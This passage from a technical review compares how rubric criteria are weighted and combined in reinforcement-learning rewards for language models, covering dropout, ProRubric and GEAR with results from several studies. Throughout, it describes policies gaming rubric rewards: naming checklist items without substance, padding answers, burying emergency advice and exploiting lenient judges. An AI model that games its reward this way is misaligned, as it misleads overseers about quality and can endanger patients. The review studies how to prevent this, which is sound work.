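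They also varied how much of the reward came from each of the two rubrics, which is different from varying the criterion weights. Average scores on three benchmarks ranged only from 57.1% to 57.9% as the ratio of reference to self-written rubric went from 5:3 to 3:5.

### How different the weights were

Two of these tests changed the weights so little that they were very unlikely to detect an effect. In the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues, 30.7% of criteria were essential (weight 1.0), 34.1% important (0.7), 22.1% optional (0.3) and 13.1% pitfalls (0.9). For these weights, Rozeboom's formula gives a correlation of 0.94 between the weighted and equally weighted totals, even if the criteria are uncorrelated. The same calculation gives 0.95 for a rubric with five rules at weight 2 and five principles at weight 1, as in the test by Yu and colleagues.

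If the criteria correlate at 0.3, both figures rise to about 0.99. Two scores with a correlation of 0.99 rank only about one pair of responses in twenty differently, and most of those pairs are nearly tied. The policy would receive almost the same training signal under either set of weights.

Comparing widely different weights, such as an expert's scale of 1 to 10 and the same scale reversed, would be more likely to detect harm, but none of these papers did so. Loye and colleagues came closest by removing dimensions, which sets their weights to zero, and they saw large changes.

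### A test that found more

Yang, Pan and colleagues set criterion weights by comparing criteria in pairs, which improved the scoring of finished responses, and they also used these weights in a training reward. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each model, they ran the training separately with each of four sets of weights, all applied to the same kind of yes-or-no marks.

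One of their tests was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model without a rubric compares the trained model's answer with another model's answer to the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | Model assigns all weights at once, averaged over repeats | Whitened weights | Pairwise comparisons |
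|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

The paper reports five measures for each model, which makes 15 comparisons between pairwise and equal weights. Models trained with pairwise weights scored higher in all 15, by 1.0 to 4.6 points and by 2.9 on average. Training with equal weights had raised the same measures by 3.1 points on average, so using pairwise weights nearly doubled the benefit of training.

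The 15 wins are weaker evidence than they seem, because the five measures in each comparison all describe the same trained model, which leaves only three independent comparisons. If the weights made no difference, pairwise weights would still win all three one time in eight. The paper reports no intervals or repeated runs.

Unequal weights also break many ties, and GRPO can learn more from a group whose responses have different scores. The gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy exploited the equal weights.

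Shen and colleagues compute whitened weights from the correlations among criteria. These weights beat equal weights by only 1.3 points on average and did worse in two of the 15 comparisons. Whitening assumes that every criterion matters equally, and it becomes risky when a developer combines it with unequal expert weights.

Suppose two criteria correlate at 0.8 and an expert gives them weights of 5 and 1. The developer first transforms the two marks into uncorrelated ones, using the same matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, and then applies the expert's weights. In terms of the original marks, the weights are now

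$$\Sigma^{-1/2}\begin{pmatrix}5\\1\end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

so the policy loses reward whenever it meets the lighter criterion, which the expert wanted. The heavier mark already carries most of the information in the lighter one, and the transformation subtracts the overlap. At a correlation of 0.8, the lighter weight turns negative whenever it is less than half the heavier one. At 0.5, it does so below 27%, so weights of 5 and 1 fail there too.

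### Moving weight toward what the policy gets wrong

Weights can also change while training is under way. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, divide training into stages and adjust the weights after each one. They sort criteria into groups by severity, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and by how the criterion changes when one fact in the prompt changes. A separate grading pass then measures each group's error rate $L_g$. The weight of criterion $k$ in group $g$ is

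$$w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

where $\omega_h$ is the base weight for its severity, $\bar{L}$ the average error rate and $\eta$ a step size. With $\eta = 1$, a group that the policy fails 70% of the time, when the average is 40%, has its weight multiplied by $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35.

Two limits keep the weights near the original priorities. A less severe criterion can never outweigh a more severe one of the same kind, and no adjustment can exceed the smallest ratio between neighboring severity levels. If each level has twice the base weight of the one below, no weight can more than double or fall by more than half. The method therefore changes the sizes of the weights but preserves their order within each kind, and McClelland's calculations suggest that order matters more than size.

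The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO with a fixed judge and rubric. That gain doesn't show the effect of the weights alone, because the method also rewrites criteria, asks the judge for evidence, adds prompts with one fact changed, and rewards responses that a second model can use to answer questions.

Their diagnosis of the fixed reward is more informative about weights. They took 1,000 responses that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a criterion required, leaving the generic sentences. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of those criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic sentences instead, the two judges still gave credit for 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

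With GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore lowered the expected mark on these criteria by only 0.18. Fan and colleagues multiply a stated weight by the judge's gain, so by their method a weight of 5 on such a criterion works like a weight of about 0.9. The difference between an expert choosing 4 and choosing 5 is small compared with that reduction.

Fan and Yoon argue that reweighting can't fix a loosely worded criterion. If the criterion is "considers the patient's location", a reply that merely notes regional differences still earns the points, no matter how many the criterion is worth. Rewording it to "asks for the patient's location" removes the loophole.

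### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a changing reward. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on medical and science rubrics averaging about 30 criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on held-out questions. The medical questions came from the hard part of HealthBench and the science questions from ResearchQA.

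With ordinary fixed weights, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A training judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not explain these results, because its error would shift the whole curve without changing its shape.

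The remedy is to leave out part of each rubric at random:

1. At each training step, the program removes a fraction $f$ of the criteria from each prompt's rubric, always keeping at least three.
2. It scores all 16 responses to the prompt on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable.
3. At the next step, it draws a new subset. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Dropping a criterion is the same as setting its weight to zero for that step, so the policy trains on ever-changing weights. Each criterion keeps a share $1-f$ of its weight on average, which leaves the average weights in their original proportions. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that a response's lead over its group is therefore unchanged on average, apart from scale, and that dropout adds noise with variance

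$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the difference between the response's mark on criterion $k$ and the group's average mark. Suppose one response leads on a single criterion of weight 5 and another leads on five criteria of weight 1. Both lead by 5 points with the full rubric. At $f = 0.5$ both lead by 2.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first response and 1.1 for the second. So a trick that satisfies one heavy criterion gives a noisier signal than a broad improvement. The paper presents this as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

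The formula describes rewards before GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, which also changes the average weights. Suppose only two criteria vary within a group, with weights 5 and 1, and half the responses meet each one, independently of the other. With the full rubric, meeting the heavier criterion raises a response's standardized reward by 1.96 and meeting the lighter one raises it by 0.39, a ratio of five to one. If each criterion is dropped half the time, the lighter one is sometimes the only one left, and meeting it then raises the standardized reward by 2. The averages become 0.99 and 0.60, a ratio of 1.7 to one, so in groups like this dropout works much like flatter weights.

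Dropping criteria this way could be harmful for an expert's rubric. In the chest-pain example, half the training steps would give no credit for sending the person to hospital, and the noise would be greatest for the criterion the expert cared about most. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention the option of never dropping certain criteria but do not test it.

### What dropout gained

The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

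| Field and model size | Fixed weights | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores but slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak with fixed weights, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50% dropout. The advantage persisted in two runs that were extended to two full passes through the data.

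The gains came mostly on criteria that require substance. In science, the share of comparison criteria that were satisfied rose from 41.9% to 55.9% at 50% dropout, while the share for example criteria rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%. In medicine, the share rose from 31.3% to 44.0% for criteria on taking the person's context into account and hardly changed for those on communication.

Some of these gains could be due to chance. Only one setting was run twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout. It scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for fixed weights. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than every medical gain in the table. The gains of 5 to 7 points in science are harder to attribute to chance, though each also rests on single runs.

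It is unclear from this design what helped. The 600 steps amount to about 1.3 passes through the training prompts, so no prompt repeated until roughly step 460. Up to then, drawing a new subset at every step was equivalent to permanently deleting a random half of each rubric. The scores began to separate soon after their peaks near steps 200 to 240, well before any prompt repeated, so the early gain can't come from changing the weights for the same prompt. It could come from generic criteria such as "uses clear language", which recur across prompts but which dropout rewards on only some of them, or simply from shorter rubrics.

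### Criteria that stand in for one another

Criteria that can substitute for one another make weights unimportant in a fixed set of responses, and they also protect a shortcut from dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement in different words and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one remains and still rewards the same behavior.

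Near-duplicate criteria are common in automatically written rubrics. For example, the rubric for a medical question about the typical age at which children suffer nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, has 16 criteria that fall into five sets of near-duplicates. Three of the criteria concern how rare the injury becomes after age five.

Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tested block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, which drops criteria one by one, at the same rate in all six combinations of field and model size. The largest gain, on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, comes from the later of two pairs of runs, in which block dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout 23.1. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

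### Reweighting instead of dropping

The same study compared dropout with POW3R, a method that Tyagi, Guo and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026 in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. POW3R multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, with larger factors for criteria on which the responses in a group differ more. The table shows results for POW3R and several dropout rates on the 8-billion-parameter medical model. The table's scores for the training judge are the stronger judge's scores plus the reported gap between the judges.

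| Run | Stronger judge | Training judge, same questions | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 28.2 | 68.5 | 98.0 |
| 20% dropped | 28.7 | 68.9 | 97.7 |
| 30% dropped | 29.2 | 67.9 | 97.8 |
| 40% dropped | 28.5 | 69.8 | 97.6 |
| 50% dropped | 30.1 | 68.5 | 97.6 |
| 60% dropped | 27.7 | 70.3 | 97.3 |
| POW3R | 27.0 | 67.2 | 97.7 |

POW3R got the lowest score from the stronger judge and did worse than fixed weights at every matched checkpoint. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that reweighting concentrates the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. Marks on a criterion vary most when half the responses earn the mark, and a criterion passes through that stage whether the policy is learning to meet it honestly or by a trick.

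This is weak evidence against POW3R. Its deficit of 1.2 points is smaller than the difference between identical runs. The version tested here also omits the original's balancing within categories of criteria and its smoothing of the factors over time. Three people worked on both POW3R and the dropout paper, so they knew the method well, but they did not check the results claimed in the POW3R paper.

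### Why the differences are often small

The tests disagree, partly because they measured different things.

| Test | Change in weights | Effect | How the models were scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Importance labels kept instead of removed | −1.6 points | Physicians' rubrics, with the training judge |
| Loye and colleagues | Fixed weights instead of model-chosen ones | Safety +0.1 to +3.0 | Separate safety benchmarks |
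| Yu and colleagues | Rules doubled instead of equal weights | +0.6 on average | Programs that check exact instructions |
| Yang, Pan and colleagues | Pairwise instead of equal weights | +1.0 to +4.6 | Mostly judges comparing whole answers |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues | 50% dropped instead of fixed weights | Medicine 0 to +3.0, science +2.1 to +7.0 | Other rubrics, with a stronger judge |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues | POW3R instead of fixed weights | −1.2 | Other rubrics, with a stronger judge |

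Four explanations could account for the small effects, and each makes a different prediction.

**The maximum may really be flat.** If so, different weights rank the responses in a group almost identically, even late in training. The dropout study contains a rare direct measurement of this. It took responses that the 8-billion-parameter models had written late in science training and compared their full scores with their scores after half the criteria were dropped. Dropping half the criteria removed only 20% of the variance within a group, which means that the two scores correlated at 0.89. The correlation would have been 0.71 if the criteria had been uncorrelated.

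With about seven equally weighted criteria per question, as in ResearchQA, a figure of 0.89 requires an average correlation of roughly 0.3 between criteria. The argument's second premise, that training removes the positive correlation, therefore looks too strong for these runs. But the sample had only eight questions with 16 responses each, and the training judge marked them. A judge that gives credit generously whenever a response looks good would itself create correlation between criteria. Repeating the calculation with the stronger judge's marks, or with responses from before training, would be more informative.

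The flat maximum effect fits well with the null results of Gunjal and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, who changed the weights much less than they would have by dropping half the rubric. It fits poorly with the larger gains that Yang, Pan and colleagues found, unless those gains came from breaking ties.

**The reward may be saturated.** In the medical dropout runs, the training reward ended between 97.3% and 98.0% under every weighting. On a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, 98% means a response misses 0.6 criteria on average. Any positive weights then give nearly the same score. If only one criterion still separates the responses in a group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that criterion's weight.

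Saturation explains why training rewards look alike across weightings, but not why the models would end up equally good, because the weights could have mattered before the reward reached its ceiling. Saturation is also an unlikely explanation for the test by Gunjal and colleagues, whose models trained for only about 300 steps and still scored below 40% on new conversations, so many criteria could still distinguish responses.

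**Every positive weight may still reward the criteria that are easy to meet.** A policy that can meet a criterion with a stock sentence will do so whether the criterion is worth 3 points or 1, as long as the sentence loses it few points elsewhere. Changing the size of a positive weight then has little effect, but setting it to zero has a large one. The results of Loye and colleagues fit this pattern, since different weights changed safety by at most 3 points and removing a dimension changed it by up to 12. The dropout runs also fit, since every version declined after its peak.

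If the explanation is right, effects should be larger where responses run out of space, because the policy must then choose among criteria. In science, every late response from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on fixed weights reached the length limit, and dropout also helped most there. The length limit may not be why dropout helped, however, because the late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. A policy that has collapsed into such templates could hit the limit without trading off criteria.

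**The evaluation may hide the harm.** In the medical runs, the training judge gave the model with fixed weights and the model with 50% dropout the same score, 68.5%, but the stronger judge scored them about 2 points apart. In the science runs, the training judge scored the model with fixed weights higher, 87.6% to 86.9%, while the stronger judge scored it 7 points lower.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in these comparisons, both to train and to evaluate, so this explanation casts the most doubt on their finding that labels make no difference. It can't account for the null results of Yu and colleagues, whose benchmarks rely on programs, or Loye and colleagues, whose safety benchmarks were separate from the reward.

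Even the stronger judge in the dropout study graded against a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with a rubric preferred a trained model that judges without a rubric rejected, so comparing the dropout models without a rubric might show different gains or none. Only one test showed large, consistent gains from better weights, and it was also the only one that relied mostly on comparisons of whole answers.

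None of these experiments compared an expert's numerical weights with equal weights while holding the criteria fixed. Researchers could test this by training models on HealthBench's rubrics with the physicians' points, with equal points, and with the order of the points reversed, and then having rubric-free judges compare the models. Identical runs in the dropout study differed by 3.1 points in one repeated setting and 0.8 in the other, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Detecting a 2-point difference reliably would therefore require about ten runs for each set of weights, whereas the studies so far have mostly used one.

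## Replacing the weighted sum

Most of the experiments so far kept the weighted sum, changed its weights and found small effects. Several research groups now argue that the problem is the summation itself. Fan and colleagues treat weighting and aggregation as separate choices. A weight scales one criterion's contribution, and the aggregation rule determines how the contributions combine, so a developer can pair any weights with any rule.

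A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that points on one criterion can make up for points missed on another. In the 12-criterion version of the chest-pain rubric, for example, eleven minor criteria worth 1 point each can together outweigh the emergency referral, worth 5. Because only one criterion is critical here, raising its weight above 11 would prevent this. Changing the weights is not enough when criteria are useful only together. If a reply must give both a medicine and its dose to be useful, a sum with positive weights still gives credit for either one alone.

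### Four ways to combine criteria

Besides the weighted sum, developers can combine criteria in three ways:

- A joint rule sorts the criteria into groups and credits a group's total weight only if the response meets every criterion in it.
- A prerequisite rule reduces the credit for one criterion when the response misses another that it depends on.
- In holistic scoring, the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall score.

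Suppose the first group in the chest-pain rubric is worth 8 points and contains the referral and three minor criteria: do not drive, stop all activity, and have someone stay with you. The other eight minor criteria form a second group, also worth 8 points. For the prerequisite rule, suppose each minor criterion keeps only 20% of its credit when the referral is missing.

| Reply | Weighted sum | Joint groups | Prerequisite rule |
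|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the referral | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| The whole first group and nothing else | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The referral and nothing else | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Joint groups prevent compensation within a group but not between groups, so the first two replies tie. Joint groups also give no credit to a reply that contains only the most important advice. Holistic scoring has no formula, so the judge may or may not let minor points make up for the missing referral.

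Some replacements for hand-set points are still sums. Yazdani and colleagues use a model in which every criterion reflects a single underlying quality. The reward they derive from it reduces to a weighted sum, with each criterion weighted by how sharply it separates better from worse responses. The weights no longer come from hand-set points, but a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

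### The reward for meeting one criterion more often

The incentive under each rule follows from how much the expected reward rises when the policy becomes more likely to meet criterion $i$.

1. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a response meets criterion $i$. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$.
2. Its derivative with respect to $p_i$ is $w_i / \sum_i w_i$. The gain depends only on the criterion's share of the weight, whatever else the response does.
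3. Under a joint rule, let group $k$ have total weight $W_k$. If the policy meets its criteria independently, it earns $W_k$ with probability $\prod_{j \in k} p_j$.
4. The derivative with respect to $p_i$ is then

$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

The table applies both formulas to the chest-pain rubric. Each value is the gain from raising $p_i$ from 0 to 1, so raising it by 10 percentage points gives a tenth of that gain.

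| Criterion and situation | Weighted sum | Joint groups |
|---|---|---|
| Referral, when replies meet each of the group's other criteria 90% of the time | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Referral, when replies meet each of them 30% of the time | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| "Do not drive", when 50% of replies contain the referral and 90% meet each of the other two | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| "Do not drive", when no reply contains the referral | 0.06 | 0 |
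| A minor criterion in the second group, when replies meet each of the other seven 30% of the time | 0.06 | 0.0001 |

A policy therefore gains almost nothing from meeting isolated criteria and a lot from completing a group. The formula has no individual weights, so within a group the expert's 5 for the referral and 1 for "do not drive" matter only through their total. The policy gains most by improving on the criterion it meets least often, whether or not that criterion is the most important.

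### Training on grouped medical criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes the most detailed case against the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with GRPO for 300 steps, using Doubao-mini as the training judge and doing three runs for each version of the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the results for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under each question's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-written HealthBench criteria that were not used in training, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

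With a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeat runs with more frequent measurements, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, works in three steps before training begins:

1. A language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups, such as recognizing an emergency or explaining the tests to expect.
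2. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, ending with a failure clause. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains.
3. Each group gets the total weight of its criteria. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group, and the program adds up the weights of the groups that pass.

The study compared this reward with several alternatives.

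| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
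| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Word-for-word grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing any criterion. Holistic scoring and ProRubric recovered nearly 40%. In the same comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 29.5 with the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with holistic scoring, compared with 62.5 for the untrained model.

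Partial credit allows some compensation within a group, and a holistic judge can let one strength offset a weakness, yet both did about as well as full ProRubric. The results therefore do not show that a strict joint rule is necessary, and the paper does not claim that the strict rule is better. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

### How far the reweighting went

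The reweighted sum is the evidence that the weights are not the cause of the problem. It tripled the weight of critical criteria (13.5% of the total), set the weights of formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to zero, and gave criteria that called for needless tests (2.6%) a weight of −1.

If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical criteria rose from 13.5% of the positive weight to 38%. An answer that failed all of them could still earn the other 62%. The multiplier would have to be about five for the critical criteria together to outweigh the ordinary ones, and about 20 for a single critical criterion in a list of 30 to do so.

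Rozeboom's formula gives a correlation of 0.75 between the original and reweighted scores if the criteria are uncorrelated, and 0.97 if there are 30 criteria with pairwise correlations of 0.3. In the second case, the policy would have received nearly the same signal from either set of weights. The null result therefore rules out only one moderate correction. Weights that let a critical criterion outweigh all the others combined might still have worked.

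A penalty for drifting from the starting model changed the results as much as the aggregation rule did, which complicates the case against adding. At the strongest penalty, the policy trained on a weighted sum kept an appropriateness of 49.3, but its coverage rose only to 28.4. With a weaker penalty, ProRubric kept an appropriateness of 48.0 and reached a coverage of 30.5, while the weighted sum's appropriateness fell to 27.9 and its coverage reached only 27.7. The joint rule therefore did better when the penalty let the policy change more.

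The researchers also fine-tuned the model without reinforcement learning, using example answers that were each the best of six by rubric score. The resulting model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained one, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench. Imitating answers selected by rubric score did no harm here, as expected with a fixed pool. The examples may have come from a stronger model, though, which would explain part of the gain.

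### Edited answers before training

To test the incentive without training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward, which ranges from 0 to 100, changed.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Mention only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
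| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward several times as much as a harmless paraphrase did. Grouping removed that gain, as the formula for joint groups predicts. ProRubric's failure clauses penalized the needless test, which grouping alone barely did.

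Deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly under every rule, and word-for-word grouping did not change the size of the drop. This also follows from the formula, because an answer that already fails another criterion in the group gets no credit for that group either way. So in this test, grouping reduced the reward for fragments without increasing the reward for the most important advice.

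None of the rules discouraged length. In medicine, adding relevant material that the question had not asked for raised the weighted sum's reward by 22.7 points. On 35 medical answers where the researchers could match the amount of added text, the additions raised the sum's reward by 41.4 points and ProRubric's by 48.8. ProRubric still adds its groups together, so a longer answer can earn more reward by completing more of them.

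One training question came from a car-accident victim with neck and abdominal pain, and its 32 criteria became four groups. Recognizing the emergency is worth 59 of 233 points and listing possible causes is worth 118, so an answer that fails the emergency group can still earn 75% of the reward. The causes group has twice the weight of the emergency group partly because summing the weights favors groups with many criteria.

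### The same rule in four domains

The study also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the domains, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged answers to 200 prompts from each on four general criteria: whether an answer addresses the main request first, suits the person asking, avoids needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Domain | Untrained | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Sum's reward for naming an item | Sum's reward for unrequested material |
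|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Writing improved under the same kind of weighted sum that made medical answers worse, so adding criteria together is not enough to cause a collapse. The reward for unrequested material doesn't predict the outcome either, since it was nearly as high in writing as in medicine. The paper doesn't explain why writing improved.

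In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, because the criteria require things like a specific derivation. Word-for-word grouping and holistic scoring recovered at most 3.2 points there, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewritten descriptions mattered as well as the grouping. Science rubrics also had only 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, compared with 27 to 32 positive criteria in the other domains. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's structure.

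The decline in science is also debatable. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers without a rubric, it chose the answer from the policy trained on a weighted sum in 262 of 300 pairs, although that policy's answers scored lower on appropriateness. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, chose the untrained model's answer in about 90% of the pairs it decided.

### How much depends on the judges

In medicine, the weighted sum did worst on the physician-written criteria under three model judges, but the size of the loss varied by judge.

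| Reward | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Grouped word for word | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 20.3 | 75.9 |

All three judges ranked every trained version in the table lower than the untrained model. Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge, recorded a much smaller loss from the weighted sum. GPT-5.6-luna scored simple grouping above ProRubric, which suggests that the extra rewriting adds little in medicine. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to prefer ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80% of decided pairs.

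DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as one physician agreed with others, with a balanced F1 of 0.62 for the model and 0.65 for the physicians. The gap was wider on complex responses, where the model scored 0.45 and the physicians 0.57.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues also found higher rubric scores with worse answers, and attributed this to rubrics that leave important faults unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to compensation. The strongest evidence for compensation is that grouping helped without adding any criteria.

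But one of the paper's main examples fits the other diagnosis better. An answer that should have sent the person to emergency care didn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters in. It included the critical advice but buried it, and no criterion in the training rubric penalized that. Compensation would mean the answer left the advice out and earned the points back elsewhere.

The researchers also tested adding a missing criterion to every rubric, one that required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

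| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to a plain sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, about as much as grouping the original criteria with their wording unchanged. The two remedies also worked together, so both diagnoses have some support. The added criterion's weight was the rubric's total divided by the number of groups, or about 58 points in the car-accident example, where no other criterion quoted in the paper has more than 10. A large weight on the right criterion therefore made a difference under a sum.

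This test favors the missing-criterion diagnosis more than it should, because the new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physician-written ones. The training judge's verdicts on it were also unreliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of cases where the judge had marked the criterion unmet on the untrained model's answers and found 52% of those verdicts unwarranted.

A third possible cause is that the judge gave credit for criteria the answers didn't meet. For the untrained model's answers, Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 27.5% of physician-written criteria. After training on the sum, that share rose to between 44% and 46%. Every run used Doubao-mini as the training judge, so the study can't show how much of the collapse would remain with a stronger one. Grouping may have helped partly because a weak judge must accept a whole group of criteria before the answer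 gets any credit.

Training logs could help distinguish the diagnoses. If compensation is responsible, high-scoring answers late in training should often miss critical criteria in the rubric. If missing criteria are responsible, those answers should meet the rubric's critical criteria but fail on something the rubric doesn't cover. If the judge is responsible, a stronger judge should reject many of the marks the original judge gave.

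A controlled experiment would train on the same questions with and without added criteria for faults. Physicians who haven't seen the evaluation criteria would write the added ones. Each rubric would have three versions: a plain sum, a sum in which every critical criterion outweighs all the minor ones together, and word-for-word groups. If the second version did as well as the third, the weights would have been the problem after all. A strong training judge and evaluators without a rubric would keep mistaken credit from obscuring the result.

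### Credit that depends on another criterion

Joint groups treat all their criteria alike, but sometimes one criterion only makes sense if the response meets another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a response that gets the facts wrong but earns credit for using evidence. In a weighted sum, the response keeps that credit.

Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to draw a graph for each rubric before training. An arrow from a parent criterion to a child means that the child's credit depends on the parent. HealthBench rubrics got about 11 arrows for 11 criteria. Each arrow has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the child's credit that remains if the response misses the parent. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the parent determines whether the child applies at all. If the judge estimates a probability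 $p_i$ that the response meets criterion $i$, the adjusted value is

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{parents}(i)} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

and the reward is the weighted sum of these adjusted values.

Suppose the judge is 90% sure that a reply tells the person not to drive, but only 10% sure that it tells them to call an ambulance. If the ambulance criterion is a strong prerequisite for the driving criterion, the driving criterion counts as $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) \approx 0.25$ instead of 0.9.

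The rule also increases the reward for meeting the parent. Suppose the referral in the chest-pain rubric is a strong prerequisite for all eleven minor criteria, and a reply meets those eleven without it. Adding the referral then earns its own 5 points plus the 80% of the other 11 that the rule withheld, for a gain of 13.8 of 16 points instead of 5. The rule gives the referral the most extra weight when the policy meets all the minor criteria without it.

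Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical, writing and legal rubrics and averaged three runs for the main comparisons. Hard gating uses the same graph but removes all credit for a child criterion when the response misses its parent.

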